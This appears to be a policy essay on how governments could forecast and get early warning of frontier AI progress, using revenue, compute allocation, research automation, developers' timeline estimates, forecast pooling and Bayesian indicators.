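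But the argument applies best to effects that depend on millions of users. One criminal group can cause great harm with a hacking model without an industry having to reorganise first. AI companies are also the first to use their own models, and they adopt them quickly. At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and those in the top tenth were using more than $7,000.

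When progress inside laboratories is fast, adoption data could therefore lag well behind it. Suppose a capability first appears in a laboratory in January, goes on sale in May, comes into regular use in October and shows up in a published survey in December. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about eightfold in those 11 months. A security agency that waited for the survey would be preparing for models nearly a year old.

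### OpenAI's revenue

Revenue figures can vary a lot depending on how sales are counted, though revenue looks like the easiest of these series to use because companies already calculate it and it comes in dollars. In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, was $70 billion. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. The figures differed because they counted sales through partners differently, not because sales had fallen.

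If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some partner sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules. According to Mills, the $70 billion figure came from an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies.

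A forecaster who put the $70 billion into a series built on OpenAI's usual method would have badly misjudged the trend. *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI’s ARR Growth* (TickerTrends, 2026) gives a data vendor's estimates for late August and late September. The table compares the trend in those estimates with the trend when the $70 billion replaces the September estimate. The last row uses the $50 billion that *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) gives for the end of November.

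| Series | Start | End | Change | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One method throughout | $44.5 billion, 27 August | $50.4 billion, 24 September | +13% | 155 days |
| Method changes in September | $44.5 billion, 27 August | $70 billion, 24 September | +57% | 43 days |
| Method changes back | $70 billion, September | $50 billion, end of November | −29% | none |

According to Landymore, revenue was about the same at the end of November as two months earlier, but the forecaster would have seen a large boom and then a slump.

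Multiplying by 1.4 wouldn't stay accurate, because the difference depends on how much OpenAI sells through partners and what share of those sales the partners keep. Suppose customers move $10 billion of spending from OpenAI's own site to a cloud provider that keeps a fifth, without changing how much they use the models. Revenue would fall by $2 billion under a method that records only OpenAI's share, but would stay the same under Anthropic's method.

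Adding up different companies' revenue causes a similar problem. Suppose a second developer reports $80 billion with partner sales counted in full. Adding OpenAI's $50 billion gives a total of $130 billion, of which OpenAI's share is 38 per cent. Counting OpenAI's partner sales in full too would raise the total to $150 billion and its share to 47 per cent. If cloud providers also filed, adding their figures would count some of the same money twice. A reporting form could prevent most of these errors by asking separately for direct sales, customers' payments through partners and the partners' cut.

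Annualising also distorts revenue figures. According to Landymore, OpenAI combines income from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of customers' recent usage. If a customer spent $100 million on a one-off project in September and OpenAI projected from that month alone, the project would add $1.2 billion to the annualised figure. A filing should therefore give actual sales for the quarter.

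Outside estimates can't replace filings either. TickerTrends put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $56.25 billion on 25 November, about an eighth above the figure Landymore reports for the end of the month. Its estimates also rose by 9 per cent in the eight days to 2 October, then by only 2 per cent over the next nearly eight weeks.

Even clean revenue data would be a poor guide to capability. OpenAI's revenue was flat in October and November, when GPT-6.2 Astra set records on reasoning tests. Insiders blamed the model's disappointing debut and customers not spending more. Revenue also depends on rivals and prices. If the price of a request halves while the number of requests doubles, revenue stays the same. OpenAI's fast-growing advertising business can also add revenue without any improvement in the company's models.

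Revenue is more useful for forecasting compute, because companies buy chips with income from sales and money from investors who expect sales to grow. Landymore cites a report that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. If the trouble lasted and OpenAI ordered fewer chips, its training runs a year or two later would probably be smaller than the past trend implies. A forecaster should therefore use revenue to adjust the compute projection, not the trend in test scores.

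### What companies keep for their own use

A company can shift computing power from customers to its own research long before it releases anything. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automated AI research, including how a company divides its computing power. The company would report how much it uses for each stage of training, for evaluation and experiments, for running models internally, and for customers. If the amount used for running models internally rises relative to the amount used for customers, that could mean AI agents are doing more of the research. Comparing the two helps separate this change from the company's general growth.

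The share of computing used for internal agents can also mislead when sales are weak. Suppose a company uses 20 units of computing for internal agents and 80 for customers. If customer use falls to 60, the internal share rises from 20 to 25 per cent, although the agents are doing no more work. After a flat quarter like OpenAI's, an official would need the amounts of computing as well as the shares.

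Companies regard those amounts as highly sensitive. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they publish normalised figures or broad summaries instead, and give sensitive details to regulators or to outside experts under confidentiality agreements. To normalise its figures, a company might set its total compute in the first quarter to 100. If the total reaches 180 a year later and the internal share rises from 20 to 35 per cent, outsiders can calculate that internal use has grown from 20 to 63, or about threefold, without learning how many chips the company owns.

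Normalised figures are enough to track one company's growth. But officials can't add them across companies, because a value of 100 may represent ten times as many chips at one company as at another. Governments need the real amounts in the confidential version to calculate an industry total.

Sudden changes in how a company divides its compute can also have causes unrelated to the pace of research. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking capabilities. In the following week, the compute allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop, so the total hardly changed. An official who saw only the Astra figure might have concluded that research had slowed far more than it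 had, and the total alone would not have revealed the restriction.

Charnock and colleagues also recommend that companies describe the gap between their internal and released models and report benchmark scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. At METR's latest rate, time horizons grow by about 77 per cent in 90 days, so a longer interval would leave officials with scores that are well out of date. Charnock and colleagues think the burden is manageable because companies already run these tests for releases. Anthropic published detailed results for its Mythos model, including a large gain in hacking ability, before releasing it.

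The gap between a company's internal and released models can widen because progress has sped up or because releases have slowed. Suppose a company's models improve by 16 points a year on some index and reach customers after six months, so the gap is 8 points. If the gap grows to 12, progress may have accelerated to 24 points a year, or the company may be taking nine months to release models that improve at the old pace, as it would if safety checks took longer. Officials can tell these apart if the filing gives the date employees first used each model and its release date.

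Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if it does sensitive work such as AI research or generating training data, even when customers can also use it. This definition makes sense for judging risk, but under it a company that did all its research with models already on sale would report heavy internal deployment and no capability gap between its internal and public models. A reporting form that covers "internal models" should therefore specify whether the term includes models that customers can also use.

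### Automated research as one input

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June the ratio had been below one. But agent hours measure running time, and an agent may run for eight hours and achieve very little. Researchers were also running a record number of experiments each, but OpenAI's computing power had grown a lot too. The company expects overall progress to lag these measures because research has many other bottlenecks.

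A simple formula shows why. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work s times and the steps have to follow one another, the whole process speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If s is 10, raising the automated share of work from 50 to 55 per cent increases the research speed-up from 1.8 to 2, while going from 95 to 100 per cent increases it from 6.9 to 10. Chan and colleagues warn that removing a final bottleneck, such as the need for people to choose the direction of research, could greatly accelerate progress while barely changing the measured share of automation. They add that many of their measures lag because they record automation that has already happened.

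Some of the measures are also ambiguous. For example, computing's share of research spending should rise as AI takes over researchers' work, but it also rises when chips become more expensive or a company starts a bigger training run.

Forecasters can use these figures to make modest adjustments to the growth rate. At METR's latest rate, models will reach a 167-hour horizon in about 9.5 months. If automation made progress 20 per cent faster from now on, they would reach it in about 7.9 months. The adjustment should include only further acceleration, because companies built the models behind METR's trend with AI help, so the trend already reflects that speed-up.

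*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in August 2026, sets out a detailed scheme for reporting on automated research. It came two months before the proposal that DiMolfetta described. The scheme would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file confidential reports every quarter and report any material change in research automation within four business days of discovering it.

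ARI would base the filings on figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of compute that goes to autonomous work and the share of the output of that work that people review. Companies' estimates of how many researchers the agents replace would only supplement these figures. This priority seems right for forecasting, because a company can revise such an estimate even when nothing has changed in its laboratories.

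The four-day report could be especially useful because officials who have only test scores may need a year or two to confirm that progress has accelerated. A report that agents had taken over a large part of a company's research would give officials a reason to look for acceleration immediately, although they would still need test scores to measure it.

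## Developers' own forecasts and the record of AI forecasting

Officials who receive only compute totals, test scores and usage figures have to work out for themselves when advanced capabilities will arrive. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, has companies estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk. The value of those estimates depends on how officials combine them and on how well people in and around AI companies have forecast before.

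### The duty to estimate timelines

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits each signatory to writing a framework for managing systemic risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. For each risk, the signatory defines tiers, mainly by what its models can do. Under Measure 1.1, it estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. The signatory may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It may also draw on "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers".

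The AI Office gets the unredacted framework within five business days of the company confirming it. The company then reassesses the framework every 12 months, or sooner if, for example, a model's capabilities are likely to change materially. At the current pace of progress, an estimate updated only at the annual review could be badly out of date by then. Under the Code, information about future plans is also "subject to change", so a company that misses its own date hasn't broken a commitment.

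METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, shows what a useful answer would look like. The company fills in the probability that it will pass its current highest tier within some number of months, and gives the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. METR left the numbers blank. Suppose a company enters 6, 14 and 36 months for the percentiles. An official can draw a straight line between the first two points and estimate a 40 per cent chance within a year. If the company wrote only "6 to 18 months", the official would have to guess how likely the company thinks a later date is. It might be 10 per cent if the range covers four fifths of the possibilities, or 25 per cent if it covers half.

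Outsiders will see few of these estimates. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks, and only under limited conditions. The frameworks that companies publish are often thin. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and the median score was 18 per cent. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, but such low scores give little reason to expect carefully argued probability distributions.

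The AI Office meets signatories in a taskforce, which discussed aggregate forecasts on 27 March 2026. On 17 July, the office discussed how data on real-world use of models could support monitoring after release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The Code has companies use such monitoring to gather evidence for their timeline estimates.

Somebody at the AI Office also has to read the estimates and compare them. The independent experts who led the drafting doubted that anyone would have the time. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they wrote that nobody had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development because of constant urgent deadlines, and they called for a foresight unit with strong technical staff.

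### Tiers that don't match

Officials can't average the estimates as filed, because each company writes its own tiers. METR's template includes a sample tier for hacking, which a model reaches when it can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Officials can check a date for a tier like that against outside measurements. For example, if the UK AI Security Institute's trend for cybersecurity holds, models should reach eight hours by mid-2027 at the latest, so a company that gave 2029 would need to explain why its estimate is later.

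xAI (2026) organises its framework around individual model behaviours, in three groups: potential for abuse, worrying propensities such as deceiving users, and dual-use capabilities such as hacking. An official would struggle to match a threshold for, say, how easily users can talk a model out of its safeguards with a threshold of eight hours of expert work.

Each estimate's target also depends on the company's progress, because it is the next tier above the company's highest so far. Suppose two companies happen to use the same tiers. Company A has reached tier 1 and expects to reach tier 2 in six months, while company B has reached tier 2 and expects to reach tier 3 in 18 months. Company A is forecasting something that company B has already built, so the average of 12 months isn't a forecast for either tier.

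The simplest remedy would be for the AI Office to ask every signatory one extra question. For example, it could ask for the probability that, by the end of 2027, some developer will have a model that completes half of a fixed set of intrusions into defended networks without help. Companies would then all be forecasting the same event, and officials could pool their answers.

### Three ways to pool five forecasts

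Suppose five companies answer that question with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 95 per cent. (The numbers are invented.) The median is 30 per cent and the mean is 39 per cent. A third method averages the log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 95 per cent has odds of 19 to 1 and log-odds of 2.94, while 10 per cent has log-odds of −2.20. The five companies' log-odds average −0.38, which converts back to a probability of 41 per cent.

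The three methods differ most in how they treat a very confident company. The table shows how their results change if the fifth company raises its forecast and the others leave theirs unchanged.

| Fifth company's forecast | Median | Mean of probabilities | Mean of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30% | 39% | 41% |
| 99% | 30% | 40% | 49% |
| 99.9% | 30% | 40% | 60% |

Raising a company's forecast from 95 to 99.9 per cent barely changes the mean of the probabilities, but it multiplies that company's odds by more than 50, and the log-odds method gives this increase full weight. This is reasonable if the company has information that justifies its confidence. Another advantage of the log-odds method is that evidence that doubles every company's odds also doubles the pooled odds, which isn't generally true of the mean of the probabilities. But one careless or boastful company can move the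 log-odds average a lot, and a single answer of 100 per cent would make the pooled forecast 100 per cent.

When five companies give forecasts and none has a track record, the median seems the safest starting point. But it leaves out whatever the fifth company knows, so an official should ask why that company is so confident. If it already has a model that completes 45 per cent of the intrusions, its forecast probably deserves more weight than the other four combined.

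All three methods assume that the companies are forecasting the same event, but Measure 1.1 has each company forecast its own models. If the five numbers were the companies' chances of building such a model themselves, the chance that at least one would succeed would be at least 95 per cent, assuming the fifth company's forecast was right. Pooling the forecasts would give between 30 and 41 per cent. A government worried about the first dangerous model needs to know the chance that at least one company builds one, and an average could falsely reassure it.

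Collecting more forecasts doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between professional forecasters and AI forecasting programs. A team of the ten best programs almost matched the professionals, finishing 0.26 points behind per question, while a team of all 274 programs finished 12 points behind. Once officials know which companies forecast well, they would likewise do better to give those companies' forecasts more weight.

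### Agreement and shared errors

When five companies forecast similar dates, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they may all be making the same mistake. They follow the same public charts and buy the same chips, and their researchers move between them. The Code also lets them produce estimates together.

Suppose each company's central date is typically wrong by 12 months, and the errors of any two companies have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of the average of n companies is:

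12 × √((1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n)

Officials can't observe ρ, but they can see how far apart the dates are. If they treat the companies as independent, they will divide that spread by the square root of five to estimate the error of the average. The table gives the results in months.

| Correlation of errors | Typical spread between companies | Error officials would infer | Actual typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
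| 0 | 12.0 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 0.6 | 7.6 | 3.4 | 9.9 |
| 0.9 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 11.5 |

As the correlation rises, the companies' forecasts agree more closely, but their average becomes less accurate. At 0.9, the five dates would fall within a few months of one another. Officials could easily believe the average was accurate to within two months, when its typical error is nearly a year. At 0.6, five companies' forecasts provide about as much information as one and a half independent forecasts, and even ten companies would hardly improve on that.

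If five signatories adopted the same industry forecast, their reports would give the AI Office only one opinion. The Office could reduce this problem by collecting each company's estimate before the companies see a shared forecast, and by asking for the reasoning behind each estimate. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. On that advice, an industry aggregate could supplement an outside forecast but shouldn't replace it.

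### How forecasts have done since 2025

The best recent check on AI forecasts is the writer Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which scored 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd suggests that when a leader promised something in six months, six to 18 months would have been a pretty good forecast.

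Some of the forecasts came from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute in which experts, superforecasters and the public answer the same questions. Todd joined the panel in August 2025. FrontierMath, in the table, is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
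| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |

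Todd forecast higher scores than most people did on FrontierMath and well above every group's average on LiveCodeBench Pro, so typical forecasters missed by even more than Todd did. Todd's forecast of a six-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 was better, and still looked on track in October. Todd may have been too optimistic about revenue, expecting $225 billion for the frontier companies by the end of the year.

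The superforecasters' revenue forecast was too low whichever side is right in the accounting dispute over OpenAI's sales. Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $65 billion in September, and adding the lower figure of $50 billion for OpenAI gives $115 billion, well above their forecast for December.

Almost nobody expected the progress in mathematics. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a problem of that kind by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one exception. He predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

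Superforecasters are not always the least accurate group. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel when AI would beat top human forecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes the median answers: 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. According to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably matched top human forecasters. All three groups' predictions again look too late, but this time the superforecasters were closest.

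Good Judgment, which has a stake because it sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the announcement. It argues in *Not So Fast* that the institute compares improving models with a human baseline frozen in 2024, using a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable every month. The Metaculus contest partly answers this objection because the human professionals there competed live. Their lead over the best AI team fell from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.26 in the summer of 2026, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

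### Inside information or different judgement

Access to unreleased models probably contributed to company leaders' better record on questions that come due within months. But a company's private lead over the public is usually a matter of months, and the researchers' median for the mathematics question was 28 years too late. Todd forecast that FrontierMath scores would reach 97 per cent in 2030, and models were nearly there by September 2026. Seeing the next model would have closed only a small part of gaps like these, unless it had also persuaded forecasters to change their whole view of the trend.

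Todd attributes the misses mostly to judgement. In early 2025, public data already showed faster progress since 2024, but Todd couldn't tell whether it would last and often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. Todd also misread low benchmark scores. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent is about as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20, but Todd had treated it more like a rise from 10 to 12. After correcting both mistakes in late 2025, Todd forecast more accurately, with no new access to any company.

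People outside the companies also made some of the better forecasts. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published by the AI Futures Project, has been among the most accurate. Events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as it described. (The project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, once worked at OpenAI.) Even this scenario underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026.

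The project's later revisions combine data and judgement in a single forecast. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecasts when AI will program so well that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

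A simple extrapolation can compare two of Kokotajlo's reasons. After METR revised its tasks and tested new models, Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Kokotajlo also decided that a horizon of one working year at 80 per cent reliability would be enough, instead of three years, because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. Going from three hours to three working years of 2,000 hours each takes 11 doublings, or about five years at the old rate. The faster doubling time cuts that by 16 months, and the lower requirement cuts it by another six. The project's own model is more elaborate, but in this simple version most of the change comes from data that METR had published for anyone to use, and the rest comes from a judgement about one model.

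Kokotajlo and Lifland work together and follow the same evidence, but their forecasts are two years apart. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines. Filings would therefore narrow the disagreement among forecasters but not end it.

The leaders' good record may also be partly luck. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will look accurate after 18 months of rapid progress, and leaders always have a reason to predict it because they are raising money. Kokotajlo gives only modest weight to respected researchers at AI companies who expect automated AI research even sooner, noting that many other researchers expect it later. A government could test whether developers' filings contain useful information or just reflect developers' optimism by showing them to half of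 a panel of outside forecasters, asking everyone the same questions, and comparing the two halves' scores after a year.

### From benchmarks to broad capabilities

Forecasters who greatly underestimated how quickly AI test scores would rise were right about the economy. Todd and most others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. An official who responded to the misses on FrontierMath by moving every AI forecast earlier would have made the employment forecast less accurate.

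The gap between benchmark results and the capability they are meant to measure also varies by field. Todd had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new mathematical ideas, but it turned out to be narrow. For ordinary office and engineering work, Naam's comparison suggests that the gap is wide and growing. Nobody yet has a comparable record for breaking into defended networks or helping to make a weapon, the capabilities that the Code's tiers mostly cover.

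Broad questions are also hard to pose. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The second question also depends on companies adopting the machines, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a 69-year gap. Rewording a question while keeping the same definition can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. The two medians were also 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than in a survey conducted one year before. Company leaders have a good record on nearer-term questions, but it is too early to tell whether that record extends to their boldest predictions, of general human-level AI within a few years.

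Governments will often want conditional forecasts, such as how much later a capability would arrive if a company had half as many chips. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists these among the open problems for AI forecasting programs, which now match top human forecasters on ordinary questions. The programs could give a small agency cheap second opinions on companies' estimates, but it is still unclear how far their accuracy carries over to unusual questions.

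The AI Office could start building a record now. A common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the average of (p − outcome)², where p is the forecast probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, so a forecast of 95 per cent scores 0.0025 for an event that happens and 0.9025 for one that doesn't. The record would grow slowly. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Annual forecasts from five companies on each risk would add only 20 a year. Many of these wouldn't come due for years, and their errors would tend to go in the same direction. Asking narrower questions every quarter, such as which stages of a test intrusion a model will complete by June, would show much sooner which companies' dates are credible.

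## Combining the evidence into a warning

Companies' pooled forecasts are only one input to a warning. Officials may also have compute totals, test scores and figures on internal use, and these won't always agree. For example, IFP notes that Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a new, higher trend line, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Intelligence analysts have procedures for weighing conflicting evidence, and most of those procedures also apply to AI.

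### Rival hypotheses

Analysts begin by writing down the rival hypotheses. For AI, three would do: progress continues at its present pace, speeds up, or slows down. Richards Heuer of the CIA developed a method called analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. They look mainly for evidence against each hypothesis. Even striking evidence doesn't help them choose if it fits every hypothesis equally well.

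*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, describes several ways the automation of AI research could go. AI could take over more and more of the work, with each improvement speeding up the next. The improvements could instead be too small to sustain further gains, so that capabilities level off. Some tasks could be hard to automate and slow overall progress. Researchers could also keep finding new kinds of work that only people can do, in which case progress could be very fast with people still central to it.

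Automation could increase under any of these outcomes, so if a company reported that AI agents now did half of its research, officials would learn little from that alone about whether progress was about to accelerate or stall. Other indicators are better for distinguishing between the hypotheses.

| Indicator | Steady pace | Acceleration | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research done by AI agents | Rises | Rises | Rises |
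| Growth in time horizons per quarter | About 1.8-fold | Faster | Slower |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed test score | Unchanged | Larger | Smaller |
| Internal models' lead over released ones, if release delays stay the same | Unchanged | Widens | Narrows |

Chan and colleagues propose the compute measure. If automation helped companies find better methods faster, they would expect large and sustained gains in efficiency.

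Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the argument in advance, because each side can explain away contrary evidence. At their workshop in July 2025, someone who expected slow progress could point out that models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, and someone who expected fast progress could reply that the models only lacked good software tools and would soon catch up. Analysts can limit this problem by writing down, before the data arrive, how likely each result is under each hypothesis, so that they can trace any remaining disagreement to a specific judgement.

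### Baselines and departures

"Is AI progress accelerating?" is too broad to answer from one measurement. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes how CSET broke down a similarly broad question about US-China relations and the state of the AI industry in 2025. CSET wrote three scenarios and listed the trends that would lead to each, such as rising tension between the two countries. It then chose measurable quantities for each trend, including trade, visas and public opinion, and asked a crowd of forecasters, mostly graduate students, to predict them.

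The study compared each prediction with a projection from past data. To put different quantities on one scale, it divided the gap between the two by the projection's confidence interval, a measure of how much the quantity normally varies. In 2019, for example, US-China trade was $109 billion below its projection and the interval was $71 billion, a departure of 1.5. The crowd's forecasts for the measures of tension departed from their projections by an average of 0.6. Giving trade half the weight raised that average to 0.8. Because the weights affect the result, analysts should fix them in advance too.

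The trade example also shows how a baseline can hide the change it is supposed to reveal. The crowd expected trade in 2021 to be $142 billion below the baseline projection, a larger shortfall than in 2019. But the historical data now included the unusual 2019 figure, which had widened the interval to $156 billion, so the departure was only 0.9.

The same could happen with AI. If analysts refit the trend after every fast quarter, a gradual acceleration will always look like the normal pace. They should freeze a baseline for, say, two years and record any change to it openly.

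The choice of baseline also determines what counts as acceleration. Time horizons grow by 35 per cent a quarter at the older rate of one doubling every seven months, and by 78 per cent at METR's November 2026 rate. A quarter with 50 per cent growth would therefore be an acceleration against the older baseline but a slowdown against the newer one.

With the newer baseline, a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 should reach about 48 hours three months later. Suppose the usual variation between models gives an expected range of 30 to 77 hours, and the best new model reaches 90. That is 0.9 doublings above the projection, compared with 0.7 for the top of the range. The analysts would record a departure and look for explanations, including a change in the test.

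### From indicators to a probability

Suppose analysts start by assigning a 60 per cent chance to a steady pace, 20 per cent to acceleration and 20 per cent to a slowdown. (The probabilities in these examples are invented.) Their first indicator is that time horizons grow faster than the baseline for two quarters in a row. They judge that this would happen 60 per cent of the time under acceleration, 25 per cent under a steady pace and 5 per cent under a slowdown.

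Steady progress is three times as likely as a slowdown, so the chance of seeing the indicator without acceleration is (3 × 25 + 5) / 4, or 20 per cent. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here it is 60 / 20, or 3. Analysts update the odds by multiplying:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 20 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The table adds two more indicators, with ratios of 2 and 1.5.

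| Evidence so far | Ratio | Odds | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.25 | 20% |
| Time horizons grow faster than the baseline | 3 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Compute efficiency does too | 2 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Internal models' lead widens | 1.5 | 2.25 | 69% |

Analysts can multiply the ratios only if the indicators are independent given the hypothesis. Suppose instead that one company has trained one exceptionally good model, which has a long time horizon, needed little compute for its scores and is well ahead of anything on sale. Once the first indicator has appeared, the other two would follow whether or not the field was accelerating, so their ratios are 1 and the chance of acceleration stays at 43 per cent.

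Real cases will usually fall in between. Given that the first indicator has appeared, the correct ratio for the second is its probability under acceleration divided by its probability without acceleration. If the ratios calculated this way fall to 1.3 and 1.1, the result is 52 per cent. An official who receives three reports should therefore ask how many different models and measurements they describe.

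The absence of a warning sign is also evidence. If time horizons don't beat the baseline for two quarters, the ratio is 40 / 80, or 0.5, and the chance of acceleration falls from 20 to 11 per cent. Analysts who record only the alarming results will come to think acceleration more likely even when nothing has changed.

An office can't track every indicator, so it needs a way to choose among them. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a method on questions about AI risk. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who produced 75 forecasting questions, and measured how informative each answer would be about a distant outcome. A simple version of this measure is how much, on average, learning the answer would change the estimated probability of the outcome. For the time horizon indicator, this is 13 percentage points.

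A rarer event, such as a company announcing that it has fully automated its research, might have a 5 per cent chance of happening under acceleration and a 0.5 per cent chance otherwise. The announcement would be strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 10. But because it is so unlikely in either case, watching for it would change the estimated probability of acceleration by only 1.4 percentage points on average, and a government would learn more from an ordinary quarterly measurement.

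Intelligence analysts usually state their confidence separately from the probability. In this case they could report a 52 per cent chance of acceleration, with low confidence because most of the evidence concerns one company's model. They could add that the figure would be 43 per cent if the indicators had a single cause and 69 per cent if they were independent. Officials would then know that the most useful next request would be for a measurement of a second company's models. CSET points out that forecasts presented only as numbers lack the context policymakers need to understand why the forecasts matter.

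### False alarms

An office that monitors AI every quarter will probably want a rule for when to raise an alarm. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a real shift in pace in any quarter, which adds up to about 19 per cent over a year. The rule catches 80 per cent of real shifts and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other quarters. Over 200 quarters, the average results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
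|---|---|---|
| Real shift (10 quarters) | 8 | 2 |
| No shift (190 quarters) | 19 | 171 |

Only 8 of the 27 alarms, or about 30 per cent, are real. An alarm is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 8, but real shifts are rare and the many ordinary quarters leave more room for false alarms. A quarter without an alarm is more informative, since only 2 of those 173 quarters, or about 1 per cent, contain a real shift.

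One remedy is to treat the alarm as a reason to check. If a second, independent test is just as accurate and also signals a shift, the chance that the shift is real rises from 30 to 77 per cent. The 30-day deadline for follow-up answers in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have allowed such a check within the same quarter, though a second look at the same company's figures isn't an independent test.

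Officials could also raise the alarm only on stronger evidence. If a stricter rule gave false alarms in 2 per cent of ordinary quarters but caught five in ten real shifts instead of eight, 57 per cent of its alarms would be real. Which rule is better depends on what officials do in response to an alarm. A 30 per cent chance that the shift is real is enough to justify asking companies more questions or testing their models again, but may not justify an emergency programme to replace hospital computers.

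Officials should not wait until the evidence is beyond doubt. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) argues from Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War that planning around "unambiguous" warning gives policymakers a false sense of security. But an office whose alarms are mostly false will struggle to keep officials' attention, even if the alarms are as accurate as its data allow. It should say at the start what share of its alarms it expects to be false, so that nobody takes the first false alarm as proof that the system doesn't work. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) likewise objects to judging warnings as simply successes or failures.

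### RAND's signals and triggers

In their RAND study, Sarma and colleagues rank the signals that people commonly use to judge how soon human-level AI might arrive. The table compares their ratings with what companies now have to file.

| Signal | Robustness | What current filings contain |
|---|---|---|
| Compute trends | High | EU notices, and technical files on request |
| Capital investment | High | Almost nothing |
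| Forecasts moving earlier | High | Estimates under the EU Code of Practice |
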